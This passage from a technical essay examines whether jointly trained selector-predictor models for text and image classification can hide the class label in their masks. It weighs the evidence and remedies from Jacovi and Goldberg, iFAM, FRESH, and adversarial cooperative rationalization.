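| Elec | 50.0 | 60.8 | 58.4 |
| Evidence Inference | 33.3 | 33.5 | 38.9 |

The masks usually contained some information about the decision, and on four of the five datasets they contained less when the two parts were trained separately. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that this doesn't prove the predictors used the information. A mask also reveals the length of the text, which may be related to the class for harmless reasons.

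The extracted words can be misleading even if the mask contains no code. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a review that reads "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector might classify the review as negative because of the word "Iran", then extract "disappointed" because it will lead the predictor to the same answer. The predictor does use "disappointed", but a reader wouldn't learn that "Iran" determined the outcome.

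An image mask is large enough to encode a class label. Eight yes-or-no choices can identify one of 200 bird species, and iFAM's mask for a bird photograph has 1,369. iFAM's training also makes such a code possible, because the selector itself learns to classify the image and receives gradients from the predictor.

### Replies to the objection

Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge that a selector can encode the class, and they address this with losses that push it towards coherent object parts. When they removed these losses and used a single part, accuracy on images of birds with misleading backgrounds fell from 86.1 to 80.2 per cent. This shows that the losses help the selector avoid the background, but not that they prevent it from encoding the class, since it could still do so by slightly altering the outline of the region it selects.

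Another experiment provides some indirect evidence against a code. At test time, the researchers removed selected patches that looked unlike the rest of their assigned part. Accuracy on images with misleading backgrounds rose by 0.5 to 1.1 points. If the predictor had relied on a code in those patches, accuracy should have fallen.

To test whether iFAM's predictions depend on a code in its masks, one could give the trained predictor the same photographs with masks from an independent segmenter. If the predictions stayed the same, they could not depend on such a code. Predicting the species from iFAM's mask alone would not be enough to test this, because a bird's outline is legitimate evidence of its species.

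Training the selector separately, as FRESH does, is a more direct safeguard because the selector and predictor can't develop a code together. Aniraj and colleagues tried a version of this on Waterbirds, a simpler task with two classes, using a ready-made foreground detector as a fixed selector. This got 95.2 per cent accuracy on the hardest group, slightly below iFAM's 97.0.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a remedy that keeps joint training. In one example, the selector extracts a full stop from a positive beer review. Full stops don't indicate sentiment, but if the selector extracts them only from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat them as a positive sign.

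To detect this, they add an attacker, a second selector that looks for extracts that make the predictor give a wrong answer. For instance, it could extract a full stop from a negative review, and the predictor would call the review positive. They then train the predictor to give every class the same probability when it receives the attacker's extract, so the full stop no longer works as a signal. This should help against arbitrary codes, but probably not in the "Iran" example, because "disappointed" is a real sign of a negative review.

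Liu and colleagues' evidence that the problem occurs is weaker than it first appears. They trained a selector to keep a tenth of each review without rewarding it for accuracy. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy in training, while one trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments. They conclude that the fragments contained little sentiment and that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns. But that predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised the fragments. The selector also had no incentive to encode the answer.

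In Jacovi and Goldberg's solution, the model first makes a prediction from the full text, then searches for an extract from which it makes the same prediction. The selector can't influence the prediction, because the model has already made it. This doesn't reduce accuracy, whereas on IMDB, Lei and colleagues' method made 22 per cent more errors than a classifier given the full text, and FRESH made 15 per cent more.

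The extract then supports the decision, but it might not include everything the model used. An image classifier built this way could recognise a waterbird mainly from the lake behind it and still highlight only the bird, if the bird alone led to the same answer.
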